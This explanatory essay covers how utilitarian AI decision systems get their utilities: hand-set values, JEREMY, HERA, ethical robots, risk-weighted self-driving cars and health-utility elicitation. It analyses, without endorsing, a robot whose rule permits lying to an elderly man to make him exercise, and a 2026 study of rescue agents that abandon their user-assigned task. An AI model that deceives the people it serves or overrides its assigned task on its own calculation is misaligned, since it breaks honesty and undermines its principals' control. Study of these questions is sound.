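# Given and Elicited Utilities in Utilitarian AI Decisions: Methods and Limits

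## What does a utilitarian decision rule need to be told?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that does the most good. Jeremy Bentham first set it out clearly in the eighteenth century. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, splits the traditional doctrine into four principles: one should choose the act with the best consequences; the goodness of those consequences is their goodness for people; goodness for people is the total of individual well-being; and a person's well-being is the surplus of pleasure over pain in her life. Few utilitarians today accept all four without reservations. The principle that well-being adds up makes the theory attractive to people who build machines, because it turns a moral choice into arithmetic.

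A utilitarian decision rule requires numbers that utilitarian theory does not supply. In AI systems that apply such a rule, a designer or user enters the numbers, or a procedure infers them from the answers, ratings or choices of patients, experts or the public.

Take a robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who will not exercise. The robot can tell him that it will end up in the junkyard unless he does more. This is false, but he will believe it, start exercising and get healthier. Or the robot can stay honest, and he will stay unwell. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, run this case through a software library for moral reasoning, and their utilitarian principle permits the lie. They also write that the principle "presupposes some theory of what is good". Before it can return any answer about Mr. Smith, somebody has to supply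 the following:

1. The options. Here there are two, lying and staying honest. Asking Mr. Smith's daughter to go for walks with him might beat both, but the rule ranks only the options on its list.
2. The possible outcomes of each option, described finely enough to include whatever matters. His health belongs there, and so does his false belief, if a false belief is bad.
3. A probability for each outcome under each option. The story as told needs none, because the lie is certain to work. A real robot would have to allow for a Mr. Smith who shrugs.
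4. The people whose good counts. Mr. Smith is one, and his daughter may be another. Nearly all modern utilitarians, according to Broome, would count animals as well.
5. A utility for each outcome, for each of these people.

The first four items can be hard to get right, but there are familiar ways to work them out. For example, a physiotherapist may know how often patients like Mr. Smith respond to encouragement. However, no record of past patients shows how bad it is to be deceived by one's robot compared with being ill.

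The rule uses nothing beyond this list. As Lindner and colleagues point out, a utilitarian evaluation disregards the agent's intentions and means. If the robot gets its result by deceiving Mr. Smith, the deception matters only to the extent that somebody has assigned a negative utility to it or to the belief it produces.

### The rule as a formula

Write *a* for an option, *o* for an outcome and *i* for a person. The total for an option is then

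U(a) = Σᵢ Σₒ p(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes option *a*, and uᵢ(o) is the utility of that outcome for person *i*. The sum Σₒ runs over all possible outcomes, and Σᵢ runs over all the people. The inner sum multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results, giving person *i*'s expected utility. The utilitarian rule is to choose the option with the highest total U(a). If options tie for the highest total, the rule permits any of them.

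Lindner and colleagues assign +5 to Mr. Smith's being healthy, −5 to his being unhealthy and −1 to his false belief. Suppose, going beyond their model, that the lie works with probability 0.8 and honest encouragement with probability 0.3. For Mr. Smith alone, the expected utility of lying is 0.8 × (5 − 1) + 0.2 × (−5 − 1) = 2, and that of honesty is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−5) = −2, so the robot should lie.

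If the daughter also counts, and her father's health is worth +2 to her and his illness −2, the total for lying rises by 1.2 to 3.2 and the total for honesty falls by 0.8 to −2.8. Lying still scores higher, by a wider margin. If the false belief is worth −6 instead of −1, honesty scores higher when only Mr. Smith counts (−2 against −3), but lying scores higher when his daughter counts too (−1.8 against −2.8). At −8, honesty scores higher whether she counts or not. The robot, the exercises and the medical prospects are the same in all these cases.

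The formula adds up people's well-being without weighting it, which is a substantive moral choice. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total as one person with 10 and another with nothing, so the rule ranks the two arrangements equally. Many welfare economists dislike this. Broome describes an alternative that applies a function to each person's well-being before adding up the results. The function rises ever more slowly, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. This rule needs the same inputs as the utilitarian one, plus the shape of the function.

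### What the numbers stand for

The formula doesn't define what a unit of utility measures. Writers have used "utility" to mean at least three things: pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, and well-being.

Bentham took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he made the value of a pleasure to a person depend on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Intensity and duration correspond to the size of uᵢ(o), and certainty corresponds to the probability. The formula has no term for nearness, so a designer who thinks that a pleasure next year counts for less than the same pleasure today has to build the discount into the utilities.

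If utility is preference satisfaction, an outcome is good for a person to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) guesses that his self-regarding preferences and his happiness agree about 90 per cent of the time, but he lists exceptions, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Economists tend to work with preferences because they can observe choices. Tomasik thinks this constrains the numbers more, since a hedonist has considerable freedom in scoring how bad a given pain is, while someone who counts preferences should generally respect what people choose. Some of that advantage disappears if the preferences that count are those a person would have if she knew more and had thought longer. Tomasik concedes that different ways of idealising preferences may give very different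 results.

Well-being is the broadest of these notions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term for whatever is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure, and desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that several things, perhaps including knowledge and friendship, make a life go better even apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Documentation that describes a system's utilities as "well-being" therefore leaves open which of these accounts the system follows.

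The choice affects whether the lie is bad for Mr. Smith. For a hedonist, his false belief is not bad for him in itself. Only his feelings count, including any distress at the thought of his robot on a scrapheap. If utility is preference satisfaction and he would rather not be lied to, the lie is bad for him even if he never finds out. If utility is an objective list that includes knowledge, the lie is bad for him even if he would not mind. So the −1 in the robot's model already depends on a theory of utility. A strict hedonist would have to remove it or treat it as a stand-in for bad feelings.

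Decision theorists use the word in yet another way, for a function that represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the things she prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising the expected value of such a function. Putting this function straight into the utilitarian sum assumes that it also measures her good, which the theorem does not show.

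Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, warns against treating a utility function that represents a person's preferences as a measure of her good. A person may prefer something that is not better for her. Even if she always prefers what is better for her, she may be cautious, and would rather have one unit of good for certain than an even chance of two units or none. To represent this caution, her utility function must give less weight to each extra unit of good. It might be the square root of her good. Suppose this is true of two people, and one option gives each of them 4 units of good while another gives one of them 9 and the other nothing. The second option has more total good, 9 against 8, but the first has more total utility, 4 against 3.

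Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that treating these utilities as ethically significant would let people's taste for gambling determine how a society distributes its income. John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that the utility function shows how important a person's various goals are to her. Broome finds this argument weak because it depends on what Harsanyi took "utility" to mean, but he says Harsanyi had a much better one. A utilitarian can still use a decision theorist's numbers, but needs a reason to think they measure how good outcomes are.

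### Ordinal and interval scales

The numbers can carry more or less information, whatever they stand for. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing any of that information. Two of its scale types matter here.

| | Ordinal scale | Interval scale |
|---|---|---|
| What has meaning | The order of the numbers | The order, and the ratios of differences |
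| What is a matter of convention | Everything except the order | The zero and the unit |
| Changes that lose nothing | Any change that preserves the order | Multiplying every number by the same positive constant, and adding a constant |
| Example | Hardness of minerals | Temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit |
| Suitable average | Median | Mean |

Temperature shows what a ratio of differences is. The step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50.

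Adding utilities is meaningless if only their order has meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one prospect offers even odds of an outcome with utility 2 or 4, and another offers even odds of an outcome with utility 0 or 5. The expected utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first prospect looks better. On an ordinal scale, however, the best outcome could equally be assigned 10 instead of 5, because the ranking of outcomes would stay the same. The expected utilities would then be 3 and 5, and the second prospect would look better.

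Sums over people fail in the same way. Suppose the first option gives one person a utility of 2 and another person 4, while the second gives them 0 and 5. The totals are 6 and 5, so the first option is chosen. Replacing the 5 with a 10 changes neither person's ranking of the options, but the totals become 6 and 10, so the second option is chosen instead.

An interval scale is enough to rank options by expected utility. Doubling all four numbers in the example and adding 1 to each changes the expectations to 7 and 6, which leaves their order the same. Adding utilities across people is different, because an interval scale for each person leaves each person's unit arbitrary. Multiplying only the second person's numbers by 10 changes the totals from 6 and 5 to 42 and 50, which reverses their order. The utilitarian sum therefore needs an interval scale for each person and a common unit between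 them.

Stevens tolerated breaches of these rules in practice. He observed that psychologists often average ordinal data and often learn something from it, though the averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. This is some comfort to a designer when one option is far ahead of the others, but it helps less in Mr. Smith's case. Nearly everyone would rank health above illness and a true belief above a false one, but these rankings alone don't settle whether the robot should lie, because that depends on the relative size of the two steps.

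### Given and elicited utilities

A given utility is a number that a designer or user enters into a system without using a procedure to measure it. Examples are the −1 for Mr. Smith's false belief and the rewards that a programmer writes by hand for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that such a system reasons in almost the same way as a utilitarian. She writes that any definition of utility has to specify the type of value to pursue, and in reinforcement learning the design of the reward function settles this. The likeness is looser than she suggests, because the system adds up its own rewards over time, and that total matches the good of everyone affected only if the designer has written everyone's good into the reward.

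An elicited utility is a number that a stated procedure infers from people's answers, ratings or choices. A researcher could ask Mr. Smith, or several hundred people in his position, how large an improvement in health would make up for being deceived, and calculate the value of the false belief from their replies. The result might be −1 again, but someone who doubts it can repeat the procedure, reword the question or put it to other people, whereas someone who doubts a given value can only ask the designer what he had in mind. Elicitation does not remove the designer's influence, though, since somebody has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to turn the replies into numbers.

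We can ask whether either kind of number measures a quantity of pleasure, preference satisfaction or well-being, on a scale that allows adding. We can also ask whether the number is justified, that is, whether there is any reason to put Mr. Smith's false belief at −1 rather than −8, which would reverse the decision. A number could be a measurement without being justified, or justified without being a measurement. A survey might accurately record how little people mind deceiving the elderly, without showing that they are right not to mind. A care home might settle on a figure after long discussion with residents and their families, and have decent reasons for it, although nobody had measured anything.

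## How do machines decide when designers or users supply the utilities?

The simplest way to get utilities into a machine is to ask the person using it. A program called JEREMY did this in the mid-2000s. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which takes utility to be net pleasure.

JEREMY's user enters a description of each action under consideration and the name of each person it affects. For each person, the user picks one of five grades for the pleasure or displeasure that person would feel and one of three grades for how likely it is. The program converts the first grade to a whole number from 2 ("very pleasurable") to −2 ("very displeasurable"), and the second to 0.8 ("very likely"), 0.5 ("somewhat likely") or 0.2 ("not very likely"). It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds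 up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

Suppose a care home has money for one treat. Taking one resident to a concert is very likely to make her very pleased, while showing a film is somewhat likely to make three other residents somewhat pleased. The concert scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the film scores 3 × (1 × 0.5) = 1.5, so JEREMY recommends the concert. A fourth person at the film would raise its score to 2.0 and reverse the result. A slightly higher code for "somewhat pleasurable" would also reverse it.

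Both the user and the designers supply these numbers. The user judges that the concert would be very pleasurable, and the designers decided that "very" is worth exactly twice "somewhat" and that one person's "very" equals anybody else's. The designers therefore stipulated both JEREMY's interval scale and its common unit for comparing people's pleasure.

The scale is also coarse. Each person can add only one of thirteen values to the total, from −1.6 to 1.6, and users cannot rate an outcome lower than "very displeasurable". If an action is very likely to leave one person in agony and very likely to please three others somewhat, the first person adds −1.6 and the other three add 2.4 together. The action therefore scores higher than doing nothing, even if the user thinks the agony should count for more.

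Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal program of this kind might follow the theory better than a human, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider all possible actions. JEREMY does the arithmetic and applies the same codes to everyone, but it considers only the actions its user thinks of typing in.

The researchers considered the theory consistent, complete and practical enough to use, but they moved on because they thought it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Their next system, MedEthEx, advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It still grades each action from -2 to 2, now for how far the action satisfies or violates the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy. It learns from ethicists' verdicts which combinations of grades should win, rather than adding the grades up.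 Four training cases were enough to produce a principle covering all 18 possible cases.

### Writing a model of the situation

JEREMY's user has to work out privately how an action leads to pleasure or pain. HERA, the software library that ran Mr. Smith's case, asks for this reasoning in explicit form. Its input is what Lindner and colleagues call a causal agency model, which has six parts:

- action variables, such as throwing a switch or refraining
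- consequence variables, such as five people dying
- structural equations, which state the conditions under which each consequence occurs
- the agent's intentions for each action
- a utility function, which assigns whole numbers to actions and consequences
- the options, each of which performs exactly one action.

Every variable is either true or false, so a basic model contains no probabilities. To apply the utilitarian principle, the software uses the equations to find which consequences occur for each option, then adds up that option's utilities. It also adds any utility the designer assigned to a consequence *not* occurring.

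Lindner and colleagues model three dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, which diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone on board unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, which saves the other three. The third is the lie to Mr. Smith. Their utilities give these totals:

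| Dilemma | Option | Utilities that count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Throw the switch | One dies (−1), five live (+5) | 4 |
| Trolley | Refrain | One lives (+1), five die (−5) | −4 |
| Boat | Throw the biggest person overboard | That person dies (−1), three live (+3) | 2 |
| Boat | Refrain | That person dies (−1), three die (−3) | −4 |
| Lie | Lie to Mr. Smith | False belief (−1), healthy (+5) | 4 |
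| Lie | Stay honest | Unhealthy (−5) | −5 |

The utilitarian principle therefore permits throwing the switch, throwing the person overboard and lying, and it forbids refraining in all three cases.

In the boat example, the model needs an equation stating that the biggest person dies if the crew throws them overboard *or* the ship sinks. Without the second condition, the calculation would count that person as saved if the crew did nothing.

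In the lying case, the equations form a chain in which the lie causes a false belief, which leads to motivation, then exercise, then health. Only the false belief and Mr. Smith's health have utilities. Health makes a difference of 10 between the options, because its absence also has a utility, while the false belief makes a difference of only 1. A quick reader of the model who saw a 5 and a 1 would probably think that health mattered five times as much as deception, when it matters ten times as much in the comparison. The trolley case doesn't invite this misreading, because the designers score each death and each survival symmetrically.

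Lindner and colleagues also offer an alternative that assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of the false belief. Their utilitarian principle sums only the utilities of consequences, so the total would exclude this penalty. The penalty would still matter under another principle in the library, the principle of double effect, which forbids acts that are bad in themselves.

For the trolley and the boat, the designers took the utilities from the number of deaths, so each life counts the same. They had nothing comparable to count for a false belief. They name the need to engineer models by hand as one limitation, and they sketch a robot that would consider several sets of utilities and update its confidence in each. Another limitation they name is that the models do not represent people explicitly, so the models have no equivalent of the *i* in the utilitarian formula. Each number is the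 overall value of a consequence, and the designer does any adding across people before entering it.

### Robots that score what they predict

Designers can't write a separate model for every situation a moving robot might meet, so Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Their "consequence engine" simulates each action the robot could take next. A second component scores the danger to everyone in the scene, from 0 for "safe" to 10 for "fatal", with perhaps 4 for a low-speed collision. The designers fix this scale once, and the robot applies it to whatever outcomes the simulator predicts.

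Their example is a human walking towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

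The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human, unless she would be equally safe whatever it did, in which case it chooses an action that is safe for itself. It therefore moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

Adding the two scores would lead to the same choice, since 8 is the lowest total, but in other cases the rule and the sum would select different actions. Suppose one action destroyed the robot and left the human unharmed (10 and 0), while another kept the robot safe and gave the human a bump (0 and 4). The rule would select the first action, and the sum would select the second. With only one human in the scene, the rule uses only the order of her danger scores, so replacing every 10 with 1,000 would not change the choice.

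The robot that Winfield and colleagues actually built worked differently. The small wheeled machine considered about 30 actions every half second, looking ten seconds ahead. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that it scored each action by a weighted sum. The sum included how close the action would bring the robot to its goal and to the "humans" (played by other robots), and whether it would endanger any of them or the robot itself. The designers set the weights so that danger to humans took priority.

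When one "human" was heading for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, neither rescue scored higher, so the robot tried to reach both humans at once and saved neither. Its successes were partly luck, because small differences in starting position and timing led it to detect one danger first. The utilitarian rule permits either option in a tie, but a robot that recalculates twice a second also needs a way to stick to its choice.

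Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the consequence engine so they could verify it with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of another program. Their version keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, then chooses among these by severity for the robot. In a small grid world with a hole, they proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and has a clear path to that human, the human never falls into the hole. They could not prove that no human ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human.

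The proofs take the scores as given. The exact scores start to matter when the total for humans covers several people. At 4 per collision and 10 per fatal fall, three collisions (12) count as worse than one fatal fall, and two collisions (8) count as better. A model checker can confirm that a robot acts on this ranking, but it cannot show that three low-speed collisions are worse than a death.

*Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Van Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017) presents a home robot that judges actions by the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. According to the survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong,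 Song and colleagues, 2025), the robot scores each action's consequences from −5 to 5 under each law, adds the three scores and performs the action with the highest total. When someone orders food, the robot checks a stored table about the family and their healthcare before deciding whether to comply.

Adding the values can reverse the priority of Asimov's laws. Suppose a diabetic resident asks for cake. Bringing it might score −4 on the first law, 5 on the second and 0 on the third, for a total of 1. Refusing might score 3, −5 and 0, for a total of −2. The robot would bring the cake, although the first law is supposed to override the second. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the values for obedience and self-preservation small whenever someone's health is at stake.

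### Risk costs in a self-driving car

A self-driving car can't be certain what other road users will do, so it needs probabilities as well as outcomes. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. At each step, the car generates many possible trajectories, calculates every road user's risk on each one, and follows the trajectory with the lowest value on its cost function.

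The probability comes from a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here Δv is the change in speed that the collision would cause. It depends on both parties' speeds, the angle between them and their masses, and is larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle, she undergoes about 94 per cent of the combined change in speed. The term c_area depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from a US database of crash reports, separately for protected road users, such as people in cars, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

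Crash data provide the probability that a crash causes an injury of grade 3 or higher on a standard medical severity scale. The designers chose to use this probability as the measure of how bad the crash would be, so harm in this system is still given, even though the probability is measured. A death and a serious injury from which someone recovers both fall within the range, so this measure does not distinguish them. Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly decline to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

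The car does not simply minimise total risk. Its risk cost combines four principles:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to all road users, which is the utilitarian part. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. J_R is a discount for risks to road users who are themselves responsible for the danger. The *w*s are weights. Separately, the car excludes trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk whenever a safer one exists. If it has an acceptable trajectory, it also counts comfort and progress towards its destination; otherwise it considers only risk.

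Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist a risk of 0.010 and the car's passenger no risk, while another gives each of them a risk of 0.006. A purely utilitarian car would take the first because its average risk is lower (0.005 against 0.006). The difference in risk between the two people is 0.010 on the first trajectory and 0 on the second. If a car also counts this difference, the weights are equal, nobody is responsible for the danger, and the greatest possible harm is the same on both trajectories, then the first trajectory's total penalty is 0.009 higher and the car takes the second.

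Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their test, but equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. Collision probabilities are usually low, so the average risk is usually small. The greatest possible harm is not multiplied by a probability, so without adjustment a difference of 0.1 in this term would outweigh everything else in the example. The designers therefore raised this harm to a power γ, which shrinks any value between 0 and 1. Choosing γ is another decision about how much the worst case should count.

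They ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did. It exposed other road users to much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more risk than the car.

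The harm from simulated accidents broadly matched these results, except that total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The test shows that these weights can move risk away from vulnerable people, at least in simulation. It does not show whether the weights are right, and Geisslinger and colleagues present them only as an example. They want a social consensus to set the weights and the risk limit, and they propose studying road users' preferences next.

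### A utilitarian rescue agent from 2026

Designers still write utilities by hand. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo study when an agent should depart from a task its user assigned. The agent drives a rescue vehicle around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and several hazard zones. The user tells it to rescue a specific victim, but it may come across others on the way. Each victim must be picked up within 45 time units, and the vehicle holds two.

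The utilitarian version of the agent scores a situation as follows:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

When it comes near another victim, it makes the detour if its score just after picking that victim up would be higher than its present score. For a victim five steps away over safe ground, the gain is 50 for carrying the victim minus 5 for time, or 45. Under the formula, a death is also as bad as 100 units of delay, which is more than twice as long as any victim can wait.

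Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared this agent with four others in 1,000 random scenarios. The "amoral" agent only carries out its assigned task. The "deontic" agent does the same while avoiding hazards. Another agent combines detours with hazard avoidance. The "dutiful" agent also does both, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. The researchers ran the scenarios once with a time penalty for crossing hazards and once without.

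With the penalty, the utilitarian agent rescued substantially more victims than the amoral agent, but it completed its assigned rescue less often than any of the other four agents. The amoral agent completed 72.6 per cent of assigned rescues, the deontic agent 81.3 per cent and the dutiful agent 81.2 per cent. Without the penalty, the utilitarian agent completed 63.3 per cent and the amoral agent 100 per cent.

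Muñoz-Avila and colleagues interpret the results with the penalty as showing limitations of "purely utilitarian reasoning". The utilitarian agent's design suggests a narrower explanation. Its calculation stops when it picks up the extra victim, so if the detour means that the assigned victim dies ten steps later, the agent doesn't count the −100 for that death. The dutiful agent, which does look ahead to the assigned victim's deadline, rescued the most victims in the runs with the penalty. A utilitarian agent that looked equally far ahead would have had reason to turn down many of the same detours. Choosing the values of 100 and 50 carefully cannot make up for leaving later outcomes out of the calculation.

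### Papers that leave the utilities open

The systems described so far all have numerical utilities, but some published work describes how a machine should reason with utilities without settling how it gets them. Zhong and colleagues found several examples in their survey. One is a 2017 framework by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia that represents several ethical theories in logic. Another, by Limarga and colleagues in 2024, offers various ways to combine the goodness values in a plan but leaves those values undefined. A 2020 paper by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel analyses whether whole plans are morally permissible, and it assumes a utility function without defining how to determine its values.

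Taking utilities as given is reasonable if the aim is to study the reasoning, since a proof about how to combine utilities holds for any that meet its assumptions. But someone who wants to use such a framework in a hospital has to find the values first, a task the framework doesn't help with. Zhong and colleagues report that authors who do specify utilities often base them on people's health, and that many illustrate their approach with extreme life-and-death dilemmas, partly to avoid ambiguity. In these dilemmas a designer can enter the number of deaths, but everyday decisions about honesty, privacy or boredom seldom offer such an obvious number.

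Testing rarely shows whether the utilities were well chosen. Nearly half of the surveyed papers that start from an explicit ethical theory or set of principles contain no evaluation, according to Zhong and colleagues. When researchers do evaluate such a system, they generally check whether it follows the principles they adopted, so a system with badly chosen utilities could still pass.

Zhong and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Krening that explicitly divides the work between a human and a machine. The human lists the possible actions and their consequences, and gives each consequence a value according to how good or severe it is. The machine then uses reinforcement learning to find the sequence of actions with the highest utility, and also displays a ranking of the possible actions.

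### What given utilities do well

A person who disagrees with a decision based on given utilities can identify exactly what they dispute. In HERA, that might be the utility of −1 assigned to a false belief, or the equation by which exercise leads to health. The software records which conditions of an ethical principle an action meets or violates, and Lindner and colleagues' robot IMMANUEL uses this record to explain its verdicts aloud. For example, it can say that the principle of double effect forbids a lie because the lie would use a bad means.

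Neural networks trained on people's moral judgements are much harder to inspect. Zhong and colleagues discuss Delphi, a 2021 model that answered moral questions in ordinary language. Its critics found inconsistent answers and showed that rewording a question could change its verdict. JEREMY, by contrast, gives the same answer whenever it receives the same grades, whoever enters them. The grades themselves may still be inconsistent, since two users may grade the same concert differently, and one user may grade it differently from one day to the next.

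Given utilities are also easy to revise, and Zhong and colleagues think this helps explain why approaches based on consequences are so popular in the field. They add that methods using numerical values tend to be easier to prototype than other ways of programming an ethical theory. A designer who decides that HERA treats deception too lightly can change one number and leave the causal equations alone. Geisslinger and colleagues see a public use for making such values explicit. If a car has an explicit limit on acceptable risk, people have to consider how much risk they will accept in exchange for mobility, a tradeoff already implicit in speed limits. People can debate a written figure, and engineers can then change it.

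## How is a utility elicited from one person?

To elicit a utility, an interviewer has to turn a judgement such as "bad, but I could live with it" into a number, using a procedure that someone else could repeat. Health economists, who have had the most practice at this, have been putting numbers on states of health since the early 1970s. Public bodies use the results when deciding which treatments to pay for. These utilities measure how strongly people prefer one state of health to another, not how much pleasure each state contains. Designers of utilitarian machines often base their numbers on health too, so these measurements would be the easiest for them to borrow.

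### Rating, gambling and trading time

Suppose Mr. Smith exercises so little that he gets breathless on the stairs and can no longer garden, and a researcher wants to know how bad this is for him.

She could use direct rating, showing him a line from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health) and asking him to mark where his own state belongs. If he marks 60, she divides by 100 and records a utility of 0.60. This method is quick, but it assumes that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in how good the states are for him, and the task doesn't test this assumption. He gives up nothing by choosing one point over another, and he may mean only "somewhere above the middle".

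In the standard gamble, he chooses between living out his remaining years in his present state for certain and taking a treatment that gives him full health for the same number of years with probability *p* and otherwise kills him. He will take the treatment if *p* is close to 1 and refuse it if *p* is close to 0. The researcher looks for the value of *p* at which he finds the two options equally good.

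Respondents in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making for standard gamble* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2020) used a screen to compare 50 years in a poorer health state with a gamble between 50 years in full health and death within a week. They went down a list on which the chance of full health rose by 10 percentage points at a time. Someone who switched to the gamble at 80 per cent then saw a second list, which ran from 70 to 80 per cent in steps of one point.

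U is the value of a year in the poorer state, and T is the number of years. A year in full health has a value of 1 and death has a value of 0. The sure option is worth U × T, and the gamble is worth p × (1 × T) + (1 − p) × 0. When Mr. Smith is indifferent between the two options, their values are equal, so U = p. If he would accept a 15 per cent risk of death but no more, his utility for the poorer state is 0.85. This derivation holds only if he ranks gambles by their expected utility, as he will if his preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

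The time trade-off replaces the risk with a loss of years. The researcher asks the person whether he would rather live ten years in his present state or nine in full health, then shortens the healthy life until he has no preference. If U is the utility of his present state, T is the number of years in that state, and T′ is the number of healthy years he considers equally good, then U × T = 1 × T′, so U = T′/T. If he is indifferent between ten years in his present state and seven in full health, the utility of his present state is 0.70.

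This derivation assumes that every year counts the same, which implies that a man who would give up three years out of ten should also give up six out of twenty. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, found conflicting evidence on this assumption, with utilities falling as the period gets longer in some studies and rising in others.

### Outcomes with several features

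Mr. Smith's robot has to compare outcomes that differ both in his health and in whether he has been deceived. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard theory for such cases in the 1970s. They call each feature of an outcome an attribute, and the simplest formula adds the attributes up:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of attribute *i* to 1 for the best. The researcher can find the utilities of the levels in between with standard gambles in which only that attribute varies. The weights kᵢ add up to 1, and she can also find them with gambles.

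She might offer Mr. Smith a robot that is certain to make him healthy by deceiving him. The alternative is a gamble, in which he is healthy and undeceived with probability *p*, and otherwise both unwell and deceived. The *p* at which he cannot choose is the weight on health. She then repeats the question with a robot that is certain to leave him unwell and undeceived, and his answer is the weight on not being deceived. (She would have to ask well in advance, or about robots in general, or the lie would no longer work.)

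The utilities that HERA's designers entered for this case correspond to weights of 10/11 for health and 1/11 for not being deceived. These weights would be right for Mr. Smith if he preferred the deceitful robot to any gamble with less than a 91 per cent chance of being both healthy and not deceived. If he began to prefer the gamble at 70 per cent, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the lie would still score higher.

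A weight measures how much the difference between the worst and best levels the researcher described matters to the person, not how important the attribute is in general. If "unwell" meant bedridden instead of breathless on the stairs, the weight on health should go up, even if Mr. Smith's attitude to honesty stayed the same.

The additive formula also needs a condition called additive independence. A person's preferences between gambles must depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute, and not on how the levels combine. Two coin tosses test this:

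- Heads, he is healthy and undeceived. Tails, he is unwell and deceived.
- Heads, he is healthy and deceived. Tails, he is unwell and undeceived.

Both tosses give Mr. Smith an even chance of health and an even chance of honesty, so under the additive formula he must be indifferent between them. He might well prefer the toss that guarantees him one of the two. His weights would then add to more than 1, perhaps 0.9 and 0.3, and the additive formula would give the best outcome a utility of 1.2 on a scale whose maximum is 1.

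A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, allows for this. It requires that his preferences between gambles on his health do not change with whether he is deceived, and the reverse. The formula then gains a term for the interaction:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the last term is −0.2, which brings the best outcome back to 1. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on choosing doses in cancer trials, applies this formula to a drug's efficacy and toxicity. It proposes weights that sum to less than 1, so that a dose that both works and is tolerable scores more than the sum of the scores for each advantage alone.

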